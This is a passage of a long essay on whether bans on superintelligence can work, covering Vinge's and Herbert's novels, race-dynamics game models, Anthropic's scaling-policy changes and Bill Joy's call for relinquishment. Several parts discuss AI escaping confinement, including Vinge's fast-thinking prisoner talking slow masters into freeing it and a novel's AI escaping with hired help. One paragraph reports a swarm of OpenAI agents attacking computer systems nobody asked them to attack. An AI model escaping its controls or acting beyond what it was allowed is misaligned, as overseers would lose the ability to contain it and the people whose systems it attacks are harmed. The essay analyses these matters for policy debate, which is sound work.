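In *The Peace War* (1984), a dictatorship enforces the ban. A group of officials gains control of an invention that can enclose anything in an impenetrable sphere. Calling themselves the Peace Authority, they seal off armies and governments, then forbid most advanced technology, especially anything that uses a lot of energy. The ban covers far more than thinking machines, and it depends on the Authority's monopoly on this weapon.

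Small-scale inventors called Tinkers get around the ban. The Authority watches for large machines and heavy power use, so the Tinkers work on small electronics, and over several decades they overtake the Authority's own engineers. Eventually they learn to make the spheres with much less power than the Authority needs and use them to overthrow it.

A limit on compute could have the same weakness. Regulators would choose compute because they can measure it, as the Authority chose energy because it was easy to see. Researchers below the limit would have a strong incentive to look for methods that need fewer operations, so a limit that was safe when the law passed might not be safe ten years later. A law could allow regulators to lower the limit, but they would need to know what the researchers had found.

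In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of physics limit how intelligent minds can become. *Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews* describes the novel's Zones as concentric regions that allow more powerful technology the further they are from the centre of the galaxy. The innermost region, the Unthinking Depths, does not allow even human-level intelligence. The next allows human minds but not faster-than-light travel. Further out, ships can travel faster than light, but superhuman intelligence is possible only in the outermost region, the Transcend. Vinge told io9, a science-fiction website, that the Zones turn the Singularity, his word for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, into something spread across space instead of time.

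Nobody in the lower Zones can build a superintelligence, so this ban needs neither inspectors nor penalties. But a group of human researchers travels to the edge of the Transcend, where the restriction does not apply, and revives a hostile superintelligence called the Blight from an ancient archive. The Blight soon extends its power into regions where nobody could have built it. A national ban would have the same problem if a builder moved abroad, because the finished system could affect the country that had forbidden it.

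In the novel, the hero stops the Blight by setting off a device that expands the slow region, where the laws of nature rule out superhuman minds, until it engulfs the Blight's forces. The expansion also engulfs many innocent civilizations, and the fast ships and networks they relied on stop working.

In *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), nobody needs to ban thinking machines, because strong AI never worked. *A Finite Future* (2011), a review, notes that it is unusual to set a big space adventure where technological progress turns out to be finite. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described how this might come about, in a period he called the "Age of Failed Dreams". In this scenario, people never learn to write software that makes full use of better hardware. Large projects fail so badly that no amount of money can disguise it, customers lose interest in faster machines,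 and manufacturers slow down. Computing then stagnates, possibly before it reaches physical limits.

The novel takes place thousands of years after that. Civilisations rise and fall, and people who can find useful programs in ancient code are among the few who always matter. People still want the work that AI would have done, and the villains, a society called the Emergents, get it from captives. They infect the captives with a virus and adjust its effects until each one cares about a single speciality, such as translation or surveillance, a condition they call Focus. A Focused translator will work until she collapses and has no wish to stop.

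Vinge had imagined something similar in 1993, when he wrote that a world run by superhuman minds might employ humanlike minds so dedicated that they would be put in a mental hospital today. In the novel, he gave that role to human beings. Even the hero, Pham Nuwen, is tempted by Focus, because it might let him hold together an interstellar empire.

Herbert's mentats and Vinge's Focused specialists both do work that thinking machines would otherwise do, but mentats are professionals with some standing and the Focused are slaves. If governments banned superintelligence, people would still want cheap, tireless intelligence, and some would try to get it by altering human minds with drugs or implants. A law that banned the machines without considering these alternatives could encourage some of them.

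*Rainbows End* (2006) is again set in the near future with human enforcers, who this time are fairly successful. In a talk to programmers, Vinge (2005) described a scenario he called ubiquitous law enforcement, in which hardware keeps improving for a few years and software makes "spectacular (and malignant)" advances. He said he was using it in the novel to make it plausible that the secret police could beat the hackers. This requires surveillance on a scale that few voters today would choose.

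In the novel, security services from several powers hunt for whoever is developing a way to control minds. The hunt's leader, an Indian intelligence officer named Alfred Vaz, is secretly running the project himself. He believes that only such control can stop individuals from destroying civilisation with the weapons that technology will soon give them. Better surveillance does not fix this weakness, because an enforcer knows what inspectors look for and can send them elsewhere. Splitting enforcement between countries should help, but Vaz's foreign colleagues trust him for most of the story.

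The police may also have missed an AI. A brilliant hacker known as Rabbit helps the security services, and the reader never learns for certain whether Rabbit is a person or a machine. In 2007 Vinge said the novel contained evidence of "incipiently transhuman players", depending on how one interprets it.

In both of Vinge's far-future novels, superhuman minds are out of reach because of physical limits or failed engineering, not human law. Human enforcers appear only in the two novels set closer to the present, where one regime falls and the other depends on near-total surveillance. These plots fit the view in Vinge's 1993 essay that laws could not stop the Singularity, but they are not independent support for it, because he wrote both the novels and the essay.

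### Novels as evidence

A novel can reveal a loophole in a rule with one convincing case. If a reader accepts that every step of Gibson's plot is possible, then the Registry's rules allow an AI to escape with hired help, and a drafter who had not thought of that would need to fix them.

The failure of bans in fiction is almost no evidence of how often real ones would fail. Novelists need things to go wrong, so they have little reason to write about a ban that works. *Dune* is a partial exception because its ban holds for thousands of years, but the ban stays in the background of the plot.

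Detail can also mislead, because each added step can make a story more believable while making it less likely. Suppose that Wintermute's escape needs six events, including the surgery, the killing of the agents and 3Jane's change of heart, and that each has a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it. The chance of this particular escape is then 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. An AI might have dozens of other ways to escape that Gibson never thought of, so the overall risk could be much higher, and the novel gives no way to estimate it.

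Herbert's and Vinge's novels are a poor guide to what each man expected to happen. In *Without Me You're Nothing*, a non-fiction book about computers, Herbert dismissed the idea that computer intelligence would eventually win out over human intelligence. He wrote that it made good science-fiction drama, "but it ain't gonna happen". Vinge set *A Deepness in the Sky* in a future where superintelligence never arrives, yet in 2007 he still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

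In *Bill Joy, 15 years on*, the Canadian novelist Sawyer (2015) replied to a reader of his article on the dangers of AI, which had mentioned the Turing police. The reader objected that he had overlooked a more important point in *Neuromancer*, that an AI's needs might be so unlike ours that it would mostly leave us alone, as people mostly leave mice alone. Sawyer answered that this was a fictional point and that there was no empirical evidence for it yet. He likewise described his own *WWW* novels as mapping out the possibility, "but by no means the certainty", of a future in which both sides win.

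Vinge's advice on scenarios suggests a better use for such stories. In 2005 he told an audience of programmers not to trust any single grand projection, but to work out several credible futures and watch for symptoms of each. He admitted that this would not cover every surprise, but it does allow some checking. For the Age of Failed Dreams, the symptoms he listed were increasingly spectacular software failures and falling demand for better hardware. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 is hard to reconcile with that future, so there is less reason than in 2007 to hope that superintelligence will prove impossible to build.

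## Vinge's 1993 argument that a ban hands the lead to someone else

Vinge (1993) rejected bans in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which began as a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. He recalled stories in which laws forbid building a machine in the form of a human mind, an evident allusion to *Dune*. He argued that the competitive advantage of advances in automation, "economic, military, even artistic", is so compelling that "passing laws, or having customs" against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

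Vinge argues that banning any advance in automation hands the lead to someone else. His argument has to cover every advance because nobody builds a superintelligence in one step. A law firm might buy a program that checks contracts, then one that drafts them, then one that negotiates. A rival that refuses to buy has to charge more for the same work. None of these customers decides to build a machine smarter than people, but each sale helps pay for the next version. Butler had made a similar point about looms, and Vinge extended it to armies and artists.

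Vinge's argument works only if someone else is able and free to build the machine, which is true when one country bans it alone but not when a ban binds everyone capable of building it. Vinge's answer was that even frightened governments would keep going. But a government that expects the machine to destroy it has no obvious reason to want to build it first. The contract program is useful whatever happens later, while the last step, building the machine itself, is useful only if the builder survives it.

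Vinge also rejected two ways of keeping such a machine safe. The first was physical confinement, which he thought a fast mind would escape. In his example, a prisoner with slow-thinking masters could offer them "helpful advice" that happens to set him free. The second was to build in rules like the laws Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots. Vinge expected rules strict enough for safety to make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous kind. Like his case against bans, this objection depends on competition, and it would be much weaker if nobody could sell the unrestricted machine.

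### A game with two builders

A simple game shows when Vinge's argument works. Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to build a superintelligence. If there is no catastrophe, a sole builder gains 10, while two builders gain 5 each. If there is a catastrophe, both players lose 100, even if only one of them built. The probability of catastrophe, p, is the same whether one player builds or both do.

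A sole builder's expected payoff is therefore 10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p. If p is 5 per cent, that is 9.5 − 5, or 4.5. The table shows one builder's expected payoff in each case.

| What happens | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| This builder builds alone | 4.5 | −12 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −0.25 | −16 |
| Only the other builds | −5 | −20 |

At 5 per cent, each side does better by building whatever the other does, since it gets 4.5 rather than 0 if the other abstains and −0.25 rather than −5 if the other builds. Both therefore build and expect to lose a little, although both would do better if neither built. Game theorists call this situation, which Vinge described, a prisoner's dilemma. Neither side can rely on the other's promise to abstain unless somebody can enforce it, because each gains by breaking it.

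When p is 20 per cent, a builder who expects the other to abstain does best by abstaining too, since abstaining yields 0 and building yields −12. Building alone yields 0 when p is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Above that point, neither builder wants to be the only one building, and an agreement to abstain can hold without penalties as long as each trusts the other to keep it.

That trust is still necessary, because a builder who expects the other to build does better by building too, at −16 instead of −20. If p is 20 per cent, abstaining is the better choice for a builder who thinks the other is more than 25 per cent likely to abstain. That threshold rises to about 82 per cent if p is 10 per cent.

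The two may also disagree about the risk. If one believes p is 5 per cent and the other believes it is 20, the first builds regardless, and the second builds because the first will. A rule that relies on fear therefore works only if even the least frightened builder is frightened enough to stop.

The threshold depends on the payoffs, which are invented. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would be about 1 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two American researchers who campaign for a halt, put the risk close to certainty in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right, a ban hands no one a lead, because whoever builds first dies along with everyone else. In the game, when p is 100 per cent and the other player builds, a player gains nothing by building too.

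When the other side builds, joining in is better than abstaining at any risk of catastrophe below certainty, but only because a second builder is assumed to add no risk. The abstainer faces the same risk and misses the chance of a gain. If a second builder instead raises the risk from 20 per cent to 24, joining in is worth 0.76 × 5 − 24, or −20.2, which is slightly worse than staying out, so abstaining becomes the best choice even when the other side builds.

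### Whether racing adds to the danger

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave a reason to expect extra risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The level of safety sets the team's chance of avoiding disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Disaster is equally bad for all the teams.

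Suppose two teams each consider losing as bad as disaster, and the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability. If the laggard drops all precautions, the leader can choose a safety level of only about 0.2 without losing the race. It then wins with roughly an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With no rival, it could have chosen a safety level of 1 and still finished first. The more closely matched the teams are, the less safety the leader can choose without losing.

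That model assumes a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether a self-interested country should race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board. It presents the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma and then disputes the payoffs. It argues that racing gives up some safety for speed, that the prize may be smaller than racers think, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. If so, an opponent's choice depends partly on the country's own choice, which the simple game leaves out.

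The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has put Vinge's argument in national terms, saying that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) quote this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and answer it with a model of two states. They assume that a state that races has a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and that a state that pauses takes full precautions. They base the 15 per cent figure on surveys of AI researchers. They then vary how harmful losing control would be, the gap between the states and the value of winning.

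When the two states are nearly level and neither thinks losing control would be very harmful, both race. If they think it would be more harmful, each prefers a joint pause but fears that the other will cheat. If they think it would be worse still, each pauses whatever the other does. When one state has a long lead, it may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the other races because cutting corners is its only chance. The country that is behind might therefore be the hardest to persuade to accept a moratorium.

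Roussel and colleagues expect fear of losing control to keep growing, which would favour a moratorium. But they also find that states are more willing to race when they are more confident that superintelligence is possible. Rapid progress in AI probably increases both the fear and the confidence, and it is unclear from the model which effect is stronger. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

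*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It describes a "suicide region" in which players race however large the catastrophe would be, because when everybody shares the disaster and the winner gains a sizeable advantage, fear of coming second outweighs the value of waiting. The two-builder game works the same way once a builder is sure the other will build. Raising the loss from catastrophe from 100 to 1,000 makes both of that builder's choices worse by the same amount, so building remains the better choice.

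The models produce different results largely because they rest on different assumptions about what one player achieves by pausing. A frightened state has a reason to pause if doing so makes the world safer even while a rival carries on, but not if the rival will cause the same disaster anyway. The effect of pausing may also differ between countries. A country with the leading laboratories could slow the whole field by stopping, since others copy its methods and hire its researchers, while a country far behind would change little.

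### What rivals need to know about each other

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their answers fit the table's 20 per cent column better than its 5 per cent column.

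The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and ask what would let such firms stop. In their model, two firms advance a technology that grows more dangerous as it improves, and a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past a certain level of technology, even without government involvement. At that level, a firm whose rival had stopped would no longer gain enough from pulling ahead to justify the risk, so each can stop knowing that the other will see it and stop too.

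The result depends on each firm learning promptly when its rival has stopped. Otherwise, both may race until disaster strikes. It also depends on trust. If a firm strongly suspects that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium of the model (an outcome in which neither firm could do better by changing its own plan) ends in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can do harm, because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to go first.

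*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a second paper by the same economists, models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. In this model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. AI companies do use new systems internally before releasing them.

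Both papers count only the firms' own losses. A company that ceases to exist loses its future profits, but the public could lose far more, so firms may choose to stop only at a level of risk well above what the public would accept. Voluntary restraint could therefore come too late even if it works as the models describe.

### How an unpoliced norm decays

Two builders can at least watch each other. Suppose instead that 20 companies and governments are able to build a superintelligence, and that they all follow a norm against it that nobody enforces. If each has an independent 2 per cent chance of breaking the norm in any year, each is fairly reliable, with an 82 per cent chance of keeping it for ten years.

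Together, the 20 actors are much less reliable than any one of them. The chance that all 20 keep the norm is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent, for one year and 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent, for ten years. For the norm to have an even chance of lasting ten years, each actor's yearly chance of defecting would have to fall to about 0.35 per cent, or one in 290.

Vinge's "someone else" need not be especially reckless or greedy if there are enough candidates. Even with only three able actors, each with a 2 per cent chance of breaking the norm in any year, the norm has just a 55 per cent chance of lasting ten years. It is most likely to last while the machine is so expensive that few can attempt it, and becomes less likely to last as chips get cheaper and methods spread.

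The 2 per cent figure is made up, and real defections would not be independent. One actor's defection, or a rumour of it, might set off several more. But actors who all fear the same disaster may all hold back, and then the norm would last longer than the calculation suggests. Past cases of restraint give some idea of how often this happens.

On these figures, even a norm that fails holds for two or three years on average before the first defection, which is useful if researchers spend that time making the machine safer. Katja Grace, a researcher at the project AI Impacts, made a broader case for delay in the 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She argued that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down too quickly, partly because they assumed its developers were in an arms race without checking whether the payoffs matched. She also pointed out that slowing down can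 begin with small steps, such as researchers declining to work on making AI more powerful.

### Promises to pause

AI companies have tried voluntary restraint. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that set stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the clause requiring it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The policy was close to an unpoliced norm because, although an officer inside the company oversaw it, no outside body could enforce it and the company could rewrite it.

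The promise had some effect. In a review of its own record, Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and that Anthropic itself developed filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons to comply. But the company could put these safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations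 on its own. This is close to Vinge's argument, but adds that a careful developer does some good by continuing to compete.

The policy says that this situation with a rival "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic withdrew its original promise after 29 months, before reaching the levels of danger at which it expected to have trouble complying. Anthropic had kept the norm but gave it up because it expected others not to show the same restraint, so the norm ended earlier than in the decay example, where a norm ends when somebody breaks it.

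Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the results were weak grounds for asking other companies to act. The American government had shown little interest in safety rules. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The testing problem would affect any moratorium that starts when AI reaches a set level of danger, however well governments enforced it.

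Under the new policy, Anthropic will still delay in two cases. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. Neither case covers a close race against a careless rival, which is where the danger in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model is greatest. Both also require good information about other companies' unreleased models, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. The obvious remedy is verification, which a draft treaty against superintelligence tries to provide.

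Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. The old policy did produce safeguards, so that conclusion goes too far. It is fairer to say that Anthropic kept its promise while doing so required little sacrifice. Anthropic could also revise the policy easily, and it lists three further versions between April and the end of May 2026.

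By the autumn the companies were again talking about restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress because AI was speeding up AI research and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access, which is also the measure that would help rivals check on each other.

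Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would match that commitment, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin also reported that Amodei wanted a waiver from American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that companies could coordinate. Companies that want to turn separate promises into a joint one may therefore need the government's permission. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that the company calling for a slowdown was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

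In November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. But he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to improve later ones. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026) added in *AI* that Anthropic was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wanted the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors do not seem to have expected the promise to cost the company much.

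Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the offer to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop. He assumed, which he considered optimistic, that six more generations of models lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, whereas Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Six waits of the length he wants in law would total 12 to 18 months, which at least reaches that range, but the true delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

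## Bill Joy's call for relinquishment and the replies to it

The waiting periods that Amodei announced in 2026 would slow work on superintelligence without ending it. The computer scientist Bill Joy had gone much further in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired* magazine (Joy, 2000). He urged researchers to give up certain technologies altogether, along with the research that leads to them.

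Joy had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and helped found Sun Microsystems, where he was chief scientist. Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, noted that Joy had also co-chaired the president's advisory committee on information technology. Critics could hardly dismiss him as someone who feared computers because he did not understand them, and many answered him at length.

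Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics, including machine intelligence. Much of his argument rests on what these technologies have in common, and some parts of it apply to superintelligence better than others.

### How Joy came to worry

In autumn 1998, Joy heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil argue with the philosopher John Searle in a hotel bar at a technology conference. Kurzweil said people would become robots or merge with them, and Searle replied that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of such machines as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

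A passage that Kurzweil quoted in the book troubled Joy most. It describes a scenario in which machines can do everything better than people. People leave more and more decisions to the machines because the results are better, without handing over power or having it seized, until society becomes too complex for humans to run. By then, switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Butler had made the same argument from dependence about steam engines.

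The author also considers what happens if people keep control. A tiny elite could run large systems and would no longer need anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might kill everyone else, and a humane one might lower the birth rate until the rest died out. A kind elite would give everybody a wholesome hobby and "treatment" for any dissatisfaction. The author writes that people might be happy under such care but would have the status of domestic animals.

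Readers of Kurzweil's book learn only on the next page that the passage was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. His bombs killed three people over 17 years and wounded many others, including Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called the crimes murderous and criminally insane, and felt he could easily have been the next target. But he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage, and thought calling its author a Luddite did not answer it.

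Of Kaczynski's two cases, the drift into dependence better supports a ban, because it would be a problem whoever owned the machines. The other, rule by an elite, depends on who owns them, so rules on ownership might deal with it while leaving the machines legal.

Joy found another way to reach the same outcome in the work of Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher. When a land bridge joined North and South America, northern mammals displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years, although their advantages were slight. Moravec expected robot industries in a completely free market to displace people similarly, by driving up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. Governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output to support people. Moravec's robots could displace people just by outbidding them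 for things both need, without being hostile or even in charge.

Joy took these passages to his friend Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This answer did not reassure Joy. In Butler's satire, the Erewhonians who would accept a machine master say much the same thing.

### Copies and knowledge

Joy thought the new technologies differed from older weapons chiefly in that their products could copy themselves. He wrote that a bomb blows up only once, "but one bot can become many". An engineered germ multiplies by infecting people. An assembler, a hypothetical machine that builds things molecule by molecule, could build more assemblers, and an intelligent robot could build improved versions of itself. If one device made a copy of itself every hour, and every copy did the same, there would be almost 17 million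 of them after a day. In the worst case, which nanotechnologists called "gray goo", runaway replicators would consume all other life. Joy feared that a simple laboratory accident could cause this.

Joy also thought that individuals and small groups would be able to misuse these technologies with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large facilities. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Nuclear weapons, by contrast, require uranium or plutonium, which are rare, and information that governments protect. Biological and chemical weapons had usually required large programmes. Nobody can contain an idea once it has spread, so Joy wanted to prevent some discoveries.

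Superintelligence fits only half of Joy's account. A trained AI system is a computer file, so anyone with suitable hardware can copy it far faster than a robot could build another robot. But training a leading system still takes a large data centre full of specialised chips. In that respect it is closer to a nuclear bomb than to a germ, because making it requires physical equipment that a government could control.

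### Why not escape, or build a shield?

Joy considered two alternatives before he settled on relinquishment. The first, which some people had proposed, was for humanity to spread into space as quickly as possible. If Kurzweil's and Moravec's dates were right, this might be necessary by the middle of this century, and most people would be left behind. Joy also expected the emigrants to take their problems with them, or to find later that the problems had followed.

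The other alternative was to build defences. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, made of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy objected that it could attack the living world it was meant to protect, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He thought shields against dangerous robots or germs would have similar side effects and would not be ready in time.

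Kurzweil answered in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that nobody would choose to live without an immune system just because autoimmune diseases exist. This is a fair reply about germs, but it helps less with superintelligence, because only another superintelligence is likely to match one. Whoever built the defending system would first have to know how to control it, and that knowledge would leave much less to defend against.

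### What Joy learned from the atomic scientists

Joy's main historical warning was the atomic bomb. The scientists who built it, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, began because they feared Hitler would get one first. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of the physicists thought the work should perhaps stop. Oppenheimer argued for going on, so that the new United Nations would know about atomic weapons from the start. Joy found this reason strange and thought the project more likely continued because it had built up momentum, with the first test only weeks away.

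The physicists also went ahead despite an early calculation that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, and nobody outside the project had a say in whether that was low enough.

After the war Oppenheimer helped write the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which proposed that countries hand over their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. Joy considered this a form of relinquishment. The report led to the Baruch Plan, which the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. The United Nations never adopted it. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Joy quotes, blamed Baruch for adding conventional sanctions to the plan, but thought Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both it and the United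 States had hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry.

The Baruch Plan asked the Soviet Union to accept inspection when only the Americans knew how to make a bomb. A country that is behind in AI could likewise see a moratorium as a way for the leader to keep its lead. Joy complained that the Pugwash conferences, where scientists have discussed arms control since 1957, began about 15 years too late, and he wanted agreement on the new technologies before anyone had the dangerous versions.

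### What relinquishment would require

Joy's chief precedent for relinquishment was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, and the treaty that followed. He admitted that giving up the newer technologies would be harder than giving up nuclear weapons. In 1945 governments could separate military from commercial nuclear work fairly well, and nuclear tests left radioactivity that others could measure. But companies were developing the newer dangerous technologies for sale, and both hospitals and terrorists could use the same research.

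Joy therefore wanted verification like that for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale", with checks on computer networks as well as laboratories. He argued that the harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, the harder it is to verify that the forbidden work has stopped. By that reasoning, a ban on all machine learning research would be easier to verify than a ban on only the research that leads to superintelligence, because inspectors enforcing the narrower ban would have to judge where each project was heading.

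Inspectors would also need to see work that companies prefer to keep secret. Joy expected strong resistance and suggested new legal protection for intellectual property, so that a firm could let inspectors see its work without giving it away to rivals. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, a news report from March 2000, called this suggestion interesting but doubted that the verification scheme was practical.

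Finally, Joy wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of conduct, like the Hippocratic oath, and to report violations even at great personal sacrifice. Such a code binds only those willing to follow it. But an oath to report violations could do more than an oath to abstain, because one willing employee can expose a whole laboratory, including colleagues who never took the oath.

The essay does not say who would run the inspections, what the penalties would be, or exactly which knowledge people should give up. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who debated Joy in April 2000, reported in *Open the Future* (2004) that Joy called for a "top-down, international regime". Most of Joy's critics attacked this part of his case.

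### Kurzweil's narrower relinquishment

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers and often defended him against people who thought the technologies impossible. But Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, objected that Joy's remedy was too broad. He thought no one could abandon a field such as nanotechnology, because it results from engineers everywhere making things smaller. Like Joy, he quoted Kaczynski, who had pointed out that modern medicine needs progress in chemistry, physics and computing, to show how closely the good and bad parts of technology depend on each other. Kurzweil rejected Kaczynski's conclusion that people should give up all technology and thought they should keep nearly all of it.

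Kurzweil would give up only particular designs. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, had proposed that nanotechnologists never build a device that can replicate in a natural environment. Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture" would allow replicating devices, but they wouldn't contain the instructions for copying themselves. Each device would have to fetch those from a secure central server, so the operators could stop all copying by switching the server off.

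A similar rule for AI might allow systems that translate or diagnose and forbid those that redesign themselves, much as the Turing Registry does in *Neuromancer*. But Kurzweil did not expect technical safeguards to contain a machine at least as intelligent as a human. In his 2005 book, he wrote that intelligent entities "have the cleverness to easily overcome such barriers", and that there would be "no absolute protection" against them. He hoped that an open market would lead the machines to reflect human values, because customers would have to accept each step in their development.

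Butler and Vinge had described the same market and expected it to favour the most capable machine. Customers can judge whether a product is useful today, but they can't know what its successors will do. Kurzweil's reply is strong on nanotechnology, where he could name the dangerous design and a safer substitute, but he had no substitute to offer for superintelligence. Someone who accepts his principle that people should give up the few designs too dangerous to build could reasonably include superintelligence among them.

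### Tyranny or the underground

Joy's critics most often objected that a broad ban would fail unless a police state enforced it. Kurzweil argued that a ban would push the work underground, leaving it to "less stable, less responsible practitioners". He told a US congressional committee that giving up nanotechnology would mean giving up practically all technology, which would require "a Brave New World totalitarian scenario" (*Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, 2003).

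In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More called voluntary relinquishment by six billion people a utopian fantasy and said that coercion would turn it into a "frightening dystopia". If only responsible people complied, he argued, they would leave themselves defenseless against everyone else.

Together these complaints form a dilemma, since weak enforcement of a ban leaves the work to the reckless and strong enforcement threatens everyone's freedom. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his 2014 book on superintelligence, still sees both dangers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he warns that a tightly enforced global ban might lead towards totalitarian government, while a loose one would leave AI to covert programmes and the least cooperative states.

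If knowledge alone were enough to build dangerous technologies, as Joy insisted, the police would have to watch everyone to enforce a ban. As long as a superintelligence requires a large data centre, inspectors need only visit those sites. But Bostrom describes a pause that lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, after which nobody could control it. A ban that begins with a few inspectors might therefore need many more later.

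Driving work underground also has some value. A secret laboratory cannot recruit openly, buy chips in bulk without attracting attention, or sell what it makes, so it will usually be slower than a public company. The delay helps if other people use it to make the technology safe, but it helps much less if the secret laboratory eventually succeeds and nobody else is ready.

Kurzweil's plan also involved policing. Besides ethical guidelines, it included regulators and "computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement organizations". He and Joy both accepted some loss of privacy but differed over how much.

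Cascio preferred openness to either man's controls. He argued that restrictions leave dangerous knowledge to secretive agencies and companies, while publication lets millions of people look for flaws, as volunteers do with open-source software. This works when defenders can repair a flaw after it has been exploited, as programmers do after a virus attack. An intelligence explosion of the kind Good described might not leave time for repairs, and the published methods would have helped careless builders as well as careful ones.

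### Brakes that Joy did not see

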